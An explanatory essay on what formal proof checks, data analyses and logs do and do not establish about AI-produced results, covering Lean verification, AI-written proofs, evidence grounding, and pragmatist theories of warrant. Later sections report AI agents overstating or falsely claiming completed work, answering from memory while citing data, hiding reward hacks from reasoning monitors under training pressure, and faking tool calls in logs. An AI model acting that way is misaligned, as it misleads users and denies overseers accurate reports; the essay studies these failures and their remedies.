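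The kernel can check the steps regardless of how anyone found them. In *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026), for example, the theorem depends only on computer-generated data that Lean re-checks, so readers don't have to trust the program that generated it.

A proof that the kernel has accepted may still rest on assumptions it shouldn't. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of stricter checks. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard, and any other is a warning sign. If an author has left a gap and marked it with the placeholder "sorry", an extra axiom appears on the list. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a bogus proof as checked, but the list of axioms exposed it.

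The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to trick the user. This caution applies even to honest systems, because a system trained to get proofs accepted has been trained to find anything the kernel will accept, including proofs that exploit its bugs.

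In July 2026, Lean accepted a mathematical "disproof" produced with AI assistance only because of a flaw in its kernel, according to skybrian's summary in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the flaw within days, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that even comparator could not have caught a proof that exploited it. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the flaw. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another independent checker, which can verify all of Mathlib. Running several checkers helps because independently written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, although a determined attacker could look for a different bug in each.

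An ordinary proof that passes all these checks is unlikely to be wrong because of a kernel bug. A more common problem is that the theorem doesn't mean what its readers think it means.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a formal version that looks right at first glance but is false. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove this version.

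Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove or refute a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows a, b and c to be zero. The system sets all three to 0 and n to 3, and Lean's kernel accepts the refutation, which uses no suspicious axioms. If the trusted file contains the same mistake, comparator will pass it too. The system then reports that it has disproved Fermat's Last Theorem and that Lean has checked the proof. The proof is valid, but the statement it refutes is not Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires a, b and c to be positive.

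The result here is so surprising that any mathematician would notice something wrong, but less surprising results need more careful reading. Some Mathlib conventions differ from ordinary usage. For example, the index of a subgroup is the number of equal pieces into which the subgroup divides a larger group, and Mathlib records the index as 0 if there are infinitely many pieces. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) warns readers about this convention and explains that it does no harm there because every index in the theorem is finite. Its Lean files also include a separate statement of the theorem, so a reader can check what the theorem means without reading the proof.

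Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of a paper. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume it did. It is better to list what the formal proof omits, as *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) does, result by result, in an appendix.

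### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. About two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running one of the company's Claude models wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the tool comparator confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the theorem.

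No one needs to read all 13 million lines, and probably no one will. The statement fits on a few lines and involves nothing more advanced than whole numbers and powers, so any mathematician who knows Lean can confirm that it matches Fermat's claim. Buzzard's own check took some effort because his computer ran out of memory and Anthropic had to lend him a 96-core machine.

The intermediate theorems deserve more caution. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of them with the papers they came from. Several didn't match, for example because the Lean version covered only the special case the proof needed. Asher found no mathematical errors, and the mismatches don't weaken the final theorem, since the kernel checked the whole proof as written. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the intermediate results should read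 the Lean statement rather than assume it matches the paper.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof ran to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the company's staff directed dozens of agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

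The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables or unstated conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues prove it in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

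For forty years, mathematicians who believed the classification of finite simple groups because of its published proof were right, but part of their grounds was defective. Unlike someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock, they had other evidence, since decades of work had turned up no simple group missing from the list. Still, the case shows how much a formal proof can add even to a result that nearly every expert accepts.

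The classification's formal statement is also harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. To understand it, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. Most of these groups aren't in Mathlib, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false. For example, if the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the statement would be unprovable. But the proof is poor evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier, such as accidentally defining one of the families too broadly. The list would then include extra groups,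 and the weaker statement would still be true.

### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 AI agents had found the solution. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean.

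Mathematicians have argued mostly about who deserves credit for the proof and what it settles, though the second is fairly clear. OpenAI's fluid blows up because a carefully designed external force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force in an option labelled C, so the prize problem as written is solved. But according to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method, defends including a force because every known fluid is under some external force. The force in the proof, however, resembles nothing in nature. Within two weeks, three other mathematicians had proved that the blow-up disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method can't be extended to answer the experts' question, which was still open when Howlett wrote in late September.

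The disagreement is about meaning, as in the example with zeros, but here the official statement itself differs from what most specialists had in mind. That would be true even if the formal statement matched the official one perfectly. Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, and people have to decide whether the statement is worth proving.

The dispute about credit is less settled. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used a similar method to make the equations for frictionless fluids blow up. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their progress. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), the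 company said it had started on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been resolved, and that it would not claim the money. The two sides also disagree about what they told each other in private. A formal proof contains no evidence about where its ideas came from. The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect whether mathematicians will trust AI companies with unpublished work, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies as the central question.

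### Is a verified answer enough?

*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness. The treatment has also passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics answered that someone with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it.

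Hullman thinks this answer overlooks the possibility that the system passed by exploiting one of the trial's weaknesses. It also overlooks that if nobody can explain what a claim rests on, there is nobody to consult when it fails. She argues that people who defend human understanding lose the debate as soon as they let others treat understanding as a pleasant state of mind, separate from the cure or the proof. She sees criticism and accountability as part of how science produces knowledge.

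Hullman grants that in mathematics, whether a result is correct is clearly separate from whether people understand it. Someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true needs only a checked proof and a correct reading of the statement. Understanding matters for further work, such as finding out whether OpenAI's method could be extended. Checking can also help people understand a proof. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about a difficult theorem of his own, so a team led by Johan Commelin formalised it in Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) report that the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and that Scholze described Lean as an assistant in finding a way through the proof.

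In medicine, a proof can show that a drug has some effect in a mathematical model of the body, but not that the model fits the person who takes it. Nearly all the warrant for Tao's treatment therefore comes from the trial. A trial is more like a set of software tests than a proof, because it covers only some patients for a limited time.

The critics are nevertheless right that a patient can be justified in taking a drug nobody understands. People took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they were justified in taking it for a headache. A well-run trial can justify taking a new drug too, especially when the alternative is an early death. Hullman's worry about exploitation is partly a reason to run better trials. If success in a trial means shrinking tumours, a system that searches through millions of molecules may find one that shrinks tumours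 without helping anyone live longer. A trial that measures deaths is much harder to exploit, and it can be run without understanding the drug.

Understanding would help with patients unlike those in the trial. A doctor who knows that a drug leaves the body through the kidneys can predict trouble for someone with kidney failure, whereas one who knows only that the drug passed its trial has to wait for another trial or for the first such patient to fall ill.

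## Did the conclusion come from the evidence that the report cites?

Unlike a factorisation, a finding from laboratory data usually doesn't give readers everything they need to check it. An AI agent might write that it analysed a file of measurements and found that a certain gene marks a certain type of cell. Readers tend to assume that the analysis the agent describes produced the finding.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found that this assumption often fails. They used a benchmark in which agents answer biology questions using data from published studies. For one question, agents had to identify which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. Zhang and Li deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data and gave the question to an agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The agent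 noticed that PECAM1 was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks under the benchmark's rules.

The agent could have remembered that PECAM1 is a standard marker of endothelial cells, or ruled out the other three genes because they are well-known markers of other cell types. Either way, it could still have written an analysis to go with its answer. A conclusion is grounded in evidence if it would change when the evidence for it is removed or reversed, and this one didn't change.

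### Why a single run can't show grounding

Two agents given the original tendon data can produce identical logs and answers even if only one agent's answer depends on the data. Both load the file, compute how active each gene is in endothelial cells, see PECAM1 at the top and answer PECAM1. The first would have answered PAX7 if PAX7 had been at the top, but the second would have answered PECAM1 whatever the file contained. A grader who sees only these runs must give both agents the same score.

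Zhang and Li use this construction to prove that no method of grading a single run can establish that its answer was grounded. Whether an answer is grounded depends on what the agent would have done with different data, and a single run doesn't show that. The person who glanced at the stopped clock had the same problem, since a working clock would have looked the same at that moment.

The proof still allows weaker conclusions from a single run. If the log shows that an agent never opened the file, its answer can't have depended on the contents, which rules out grounding. A log full of relevant calculations makes grounding more likely, but it is far from decisive, because Opus's runs on the intact tendon data looked like the work of a careful analyst.

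### Removing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li therefore ran each agent on several versions of the same files. A harmless edit shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the donors. A "withdrawal" removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting PECAM1. A "flip" made the data support a different answer. In the tendon data, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 appeared to mark endothelial cells.

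They chose a statistic for every question in advance to determine which answer each version supported, and recomputed it after every edit. For the tendon question, the statistic was each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They also had to remove other clues, because during development one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

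Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of runs in which the agent passes all three of these tests:

- It answers correctly on the original data.
- After the withdrawal, it changes its answer or states that the data can't settle the question.
- After the flip, it gives the answer that the altered data support.

On the tendon question, all 16 runs were correct with the original data. Five changed their answer to match the data when it was flipped, and three of those five also reacted when it was withdrawn, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16, or 19%.

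The table gives the results over all 18 questions, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

On average, the Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation doesn't explain the drop, since the agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases after a harmless edit, the same rate as when they ran again on unchanged data. After data was withdrawn, only 35% of the Claude runs stated that the data couldn't settle the question, and 84% of those runs still chose the original answer.

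The 41% probably understates how much the agents used the data. An agent might find that the three remaining genes are nearly inactive in endothelial cells and, if one of the four options must be right, reasonably infer that the missing gene is the marker. This inference uses the data, but evidence-grounded accuracy counts it as a failure because the answer didn't change after the withdrawal. About one in five correct runs fitted this pattern, keeping the answer after the withdrawal but following the flip. The 61% of Claude runs that followed the flip may therefore be the fairer figure, though many answers still didn't change when the data did.

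The study is also small. Of the benchmark's 193 questions, only 22 could be answered by computing a simple statistic on the supplied data, and for four of those the data didn't support the official answer. With 18 questions left, a single one can move a result by more than five percentage points. Haiku's lead in evidence-grounded accuracy could easily be due to chance. Part of that lead also came from cases where Haiku changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't state that evidence was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires that statement, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

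Zhang and Li also used four genetics problems whose creators had generated synthetic data, so a model had little to remember. Opus solved these 42% of the time, Sonnet 17% and Haiku never. When the data changed, the models' answers changed about as often as they matched across two runs on the same file. The models did poorly on these problems because they analyzed the data badly, not because they preferred remembered answers.

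The clearest evidence that memory competes with data came from ten of the biology questions about genes. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name, in both the data and the question, with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed the flip rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could analyse the data in both cases, but when they recognised the genes, they often didn't base their answers on the analysis.

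### Is it a defect to remember the answer?

An agent that kept answering PECAM1 was still factually correct. A biologist who saw PAX7 apparently marking endothelial cells would suspect that someone had mixed up the labels, because decades of laboratory work support the usual marker and one odd file shouldn't outweigh that work. The tendon question even asked which gene an actual study had used, and editing the file afterwards can't change that.

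Suppose that before seeing the file, a biologist thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that the marker is PECAM1 and not PAX7. Suppose also that, because mix-ups happen, a file pointing to PAX7 is only 20 times as likely if PAX7 is the marker as it is if PECAM1 is. The odds become 99 to 20, or an 83% chance that the marker is PECAM1. She should keep her answer, but with less confidence, and tell her readers that the data pointed to PAX7.

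Most of the runs that kept the original answer after a flip never mentioned a conflict, according to Zhang and Li. This omission is a more serious fault than the use of memory. A reader told "the data show PECAM1" believes there is new evidence, when the agent has only repeated old evidence. The answer may be well supported, but someone who already knows the textbook learns nothing from it. If ten laboratories each gave an agent their own data and got the remembered answer back, they might publish ten confirmations even though none of the ten datasets could have changed the answer.

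Remembered answers are also least reliable where new data matter most. Laboratories collect new data partly to find exceptions, such as a diseased tissue where a familiar gene behaves differently, and an agent that relies on textbook knowledge will get those exceptions wrong even though it gets the ordinary cases right.

*GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, which found that these models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Long written reasoning can therefore be a search through memory, so it doesn't show that a model worked out its answer from the file it was given.

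Hiding the names, as Zhang and Li did, is a practical remedy for some questions. The agent analyses coded data, and the researchers restore the names once it has committed to an answer. They can then combine the result with what biologists already know, without counting the same knowledge twice. Zhang and Li found that an agent's statement about how well the data supports its answer also helps show whether the answer came from the data. Of the runs that followed a flip, 84% claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer.

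### Does written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Reading a reasoning model's written reasoning seems to be a more direct way to learn why it reached a conclusion. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes what influenced the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes one way to test this. The researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, readers would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign of what had prompted it. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones, but the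 method still works because it compares two runs instead of relying on the model's account of one.

Another approach is to put errors into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did this to the worked steps of mathematics problems and had 13 models continue from there. An arithmetic mistake cut the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, so their answers depended on the written steps. Larger models lost much less, which is harder to interpret. They might have corrected the mistake, or they might have reached their answers without using the steps, and the written reasoning would be misleading only in the second case.

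Training can make reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

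Together these figures are worse than the last one alone. If the 26% rise applied to actual hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This was one small run, but it illustrates why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

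### Citations and reasons found afterwards

Reasons that a system finds after reaching its answer can still be good reasons. Mathematicians often guess that a theorem is true before they find a proof, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof either way. Similarly, if a model recalls a fact and then finds a source that supports it, a reader who checks the source has good grounds to believe the fact, just as if the model had found the source first.

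Whether the conclusion came from the cited evidence matters to readers who don't check the sources. A system that looks for support only after choosing an answer can usually find some, even for a false claim, and it has no reason to cite sources that disagree. Reading the cited pages can show that they support the claim, but not what the system left out. Finding that takes an independent search, which experts sometimes do when they audit AI-written research reports.

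A citation can fail to support a claim even when the source is real and accurate. Suppose a report states that a drug prevents strokes in people over 80 and cites a trial that found this in people aged 50 to 65. The citation would pass a quick check, because the link works, the trial is sound and the page mentions strokes. But the trial doesn't support the claim, because its participants were younger than the people the claim is about.

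Some evidence suggests that agents often go beyond their sources. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi-k2.5 carried out almost 5,000 simulated workplace tasks. It averaged 3.7 out of 5 on whether its tools' outputs supported its claims. A language model did the grading and Kimi itself simulated the tools, so the score is only a rough indication.

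### Does approval from a second model help?

Agents often pass a claim to another program before reporting it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this can make a claim look better supported without adding any support. In their example, an agent uses a tool called "risk expert", which only sends the agent's question to another language model. The model replies "High risk", and the software records this reply as a tool result, just as it would a temperature reading or a database entry. The agent then bases its recommendation on the reply as if it were an observation.

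"Semantic laundering", a term modelled on money laundering, means treating a claim as warranted because it has moved from one program to another. On this account, a claim gains warrant only from new observations or independently validated rules of inference, and moving it between programs provides neither.

Romanchuk and Bondar's central theorem rests on three assumptions about how developers commonly build agents. The software treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and statements written by language models can affect how firmly the system asserts a claim. Suppose such an agent makes a claim, and a tool containing a second model approves it. The software records the approval as an observation and asserts the claim more firmly. Romanchuk and Bondar consider this circular, because one generated statement has certified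 another, and they conclude that a better second model wouldn't help.

The argument is right that the label "tool result" adds nothing, but it goes too far in dismissing the second model. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. A second model approves 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so it approves 72 true claims and 6 false ones. An approved claim is then 92% likely to be true, up from 80%. If the second model shares the agent's misconceptions and approves 90% of the false claims too, the figure stays at 80%. Approval adds warrant to the extent that the second model can tell the agent's true claims from its false ones. A better model might well be better at this, but someone has to measure it.

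Zhang and Li asked language models to grade their agents' work. They gave the graders a condensed log of each analysis and the original answer key, but didn't tell them that the data might have changed. When a grader using Opus 5.5 compared a run that had followed flipped data with one that had not, it scored the run that followed the data higher only about 12% of the time. This rose to 83% after Zhang and Li told it that matching the key wasn't enough. With the same instruction, a grader using GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 10% to 73%. The same grader model can therefore reward ungrounded answers or detect them, depending on what it is told to check.

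As a remedy, Romanchuk and Bondar propose labeling tools by what they do. "Observers", such as sensors and database queries, bring in facts about the world. "Computations", such as sorting a list, derive results from facts already collected. "Generators", such as language models, produce statements that the software should never count as observations. Lean's kernel would be a computation, which is why its check of a proof is much stronger evidence than a second model's assessment.

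This is a sensible rule, but labelling the tool isn't always enough. A database query shows only what the database contains, and another agent may have written the entry. If an agent records "all tests passed" in a file without running the tests, the next agent that opens the file will see an ordinary record. So the label has to stay with the statement wherever the software copies it.

### Work that agents report but didn't do

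Reports on an agent's own work are a simple case, because the evidence is the work itself, which software can record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. All the files for each task fit within the models' context windows. The prompts asked the agents to describe how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to lie.

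Smyth and colleagues then compared each report with the log. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. It didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted that the review was partial in only 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

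These reports hid defects that the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that somebody still had to review the remaining files.

The tasks were deliberately demanding, with large collections of files and defects whose evidence was spread across several places, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate of everyday rates in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared a sample of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports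 (37%).

Most such claims overstate real work rather than invent it. This was true of 69% of a separate set of 339 faulty claims, which agents had admitted after users challenged them. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place and corrected this only after the user questioned the report. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after sending a fix. The health check had succeeded, but on the previous version of the site. This is the same kind of error as citing a trial on the wrong age group.

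Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of success. A person or model that grades only the final report may prefer one that claims a complete review to one that admits a gap, and claiming to have read a file takes less work than reading it. This would be the same incentive that leads models to guess on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They note that OpenAI had already tried to correct its o3 model's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In this study, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

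Some false reports are more innocent, because the agent had real evidence but too little of it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each of these agents had tested the database and seen the test succeed, because the test happened to run in the moment before the fault returned. A single successful test was not enough to show that the repair would last.

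### Checking the logs and the result

The simplest remedy is to inspect what the agent was supposed to change. *Incident-Arena* checked the database itself after each run and caught all 11 false reports. The check has to test the right system, and for long enough. A test of the old website would have shown that it was healthy, and a single test of the database could have succeeded by luck, as the agents' own tests did.

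An agent can complete a task and still describe tests that it never ran, so someone has to compare the report with the log as well as inspect the result. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to make this comparison. It lists the checkable claims in a report, looks for evidence of each in the log, and checks whether the evidence concerns the right object, version and conditions. It found 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and it was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When they gave the same model the same log and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% and was right about 79% of those it flagged.

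The detector is a language model judging another model's claims, so Romanchuk and Bondar would call it a generator. It adds warrant because its judgments draw on a record that the report's author didn't write for the occasion, and because researchers have measured how often it is right. It still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight.

This approach depends on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents, expecting a grader to read their logs, experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that records an agent's actions should therefore run where the agent can't alter it, and developers shouldn't accept the agent's own summary as the log.

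For some tasks, the log is the only thing to check. Anyone can check a database repair by testing the database, but a security review that finds no problems leaves the files unchanged, so only the log can show whether the agent opened them. Even a complete log can't show that the agent would have recognised a problem. To find that out, someone has to plant a defect and see whether the agent reports it.

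## What is shown when someone acts on a conclusion?

A good log can show what an AI system did with its data, but not whether a drug will slow a disease or whether a compound that nobody has made would be stable. To find out, somebody has to give the drug to living cells, or heat the compound's ingredients in a furnace, and see what happens. Pragmatism, a school of philosophy that began in the United States around 1870, based its account of knowledge on tests like these.

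### Peirce and Dewey on consequences

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce proposed that we find out what an idea means by asking what effects its object would have that could conceivably matter in practice. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object. When we call something hard, for example, we mean that many other substances won't scratch it. Peirce also held that a belief is a rule for action, so two people who would act alike in every possible situation hold the same belief, even if they word it differently.

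An AI system's conclusion that "this gene drives the disease" could mean that blocking the gene would change the course of the disease, or only that the gene is more active in patients than in healthy people. Both claims fit the same measurements, but only someone who believes the first, stronger claim has a reason to develop a drug that blocks the gene.

Peirce tested his rule by asking whether a diamond is hard if it forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. In 1878 he thought that we could say hard things stay soft until something presses on them, and that only habits of speech stop us. He later changed his mind and held that hardness depends on what would happen in a test, even if nobody carries it out. The later view is better for predictions, because a compound that nobody has made is already stable or unstable, and we find out which by trying to make it in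 a furnace.

John Dewey treated action as part of knowing. In *Logic* (1938), he argues that every inquiry changes something in the inquirer's surroundings, even if they only turn their head to see better, and that an experiment does this deliberately. *The Concept of Warranted Assertibility in Dewey* (da Silva and Efken, 2020) quotes his five steps of inquiry. Suppose a motorist finds that her car won't start. She narrows the fault down to the electrics, guesses that the battery is flat, and works out that the headlights should then be dim. The fifth step is to switch on the headlights and check. A language model can do the three middle steps in seconds, but somebody still has to test the headlights.

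For Dewey, inquiry ends when it has removed the need for the doubt that started it, and a claim that reaches this point has what he called warranted assertibility. He didn't think any such ending was final, since every solution creates new problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that he also reserved "true" and "false" for the settled results of inquiry. An untested claim is only a working proposal, neither true nor false. On this view, a file of 10,000 untested hypotheses from an AI system contains no truths. That is difficult to accept, because some of the hypotheses seem to be true already, just as the diamond seems to be hard before anyone touches it. But Dewey was right that nobody yet has the warrant to assert them.

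### A false belief can work

Critics soon objected that useful beliefs can be false. For example, people long believed that foul air from marshes caused malaria. When they acted on this belief and drained marshes, malaria declined because the mosquitoes that spread it had lost their breeding grounds. Bertrand Russell pressed the objection in 1910 against William James, the pragmatist who came closest to equating truth with usefulness.

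James said he meant usefulness in the long run and on the whole, and the bad-air theory did eventually fail. In 1900 two doctors, Louis Sambon and George Low, spent the malaria season in a mesh-screened hut near Rome. They breathed the marsh air every night, but mosquitoes couldn't reach them, and neither caught malaria. Peirce's rule also counts against the theory, because the rule covers every conceivable effect of a belief, not only the one people happened to notice.

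Dewey replied that Russell had misread him. According to da Silva and Efken, he denied that warranted assertibility was the same as truth. He defined truth as Peirce did, as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree. Some later pragmatists, such as Cheryl Misak, describe what people commit themselves to when they call a claim true, rather than defining truth. These commitments include giving reasons for the claim and saying how others could check it.

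These replies are good enough for a theory of warrant, which only requires success to be evidence of truth. But under them a single success may still be weak evidence, as with the drained marshes, and they don't provide a way to tell weak evidence from strong.

### How much is a result worth?

A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Malaria was about equally likely to decline after drainage whether bad air or mosquitoes carried it, so the decline didn't favor either theory. The doctors were likely to stay healthy in the hut if mosquitoes carried malaria, but unlikely to if bad air did. Peirce called pragmatism a "laboratory philosophy" in much this spirit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008), people run an experiment expecting that some predetermined effect will not appear if the hypothesis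 is false.

Probability theory makes this exact. The odds that a claim is true, after a result, are

odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false).

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 drug targets (molecules that a drug might act on to treat a disease), and 5% of them are real. An assay (a laboratory test) is positive for 80% of real targets and 20% of false ones. A second, independent assay is also positive for 80% of real targets, but for only 5% of false ones.

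| Stage | Real targets | False targets | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Positive in the first assay | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Positive in both assays | 320 | 95 | 77% |

After one positive result, a proposed target is still probably false, because false targets far outnumbered real ones at the start. Most of the people the face classifier flagged would not have been criminals for the same reason. The second assay is far more informative because it lets through fewer false targets, not because it detects more real ones.

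The 20% and 5% account for other causes of success. A patient may recover after taking a drug because the illness was ending anyway, and cells may respond to a chemical because it is mildly poisonous. Experimenters include a control group, which gets a dummy treatment or none, to measure how often the result occurs without the supposed cause. Without that measurement, nobody knows how strongly a success supports the conclusion.

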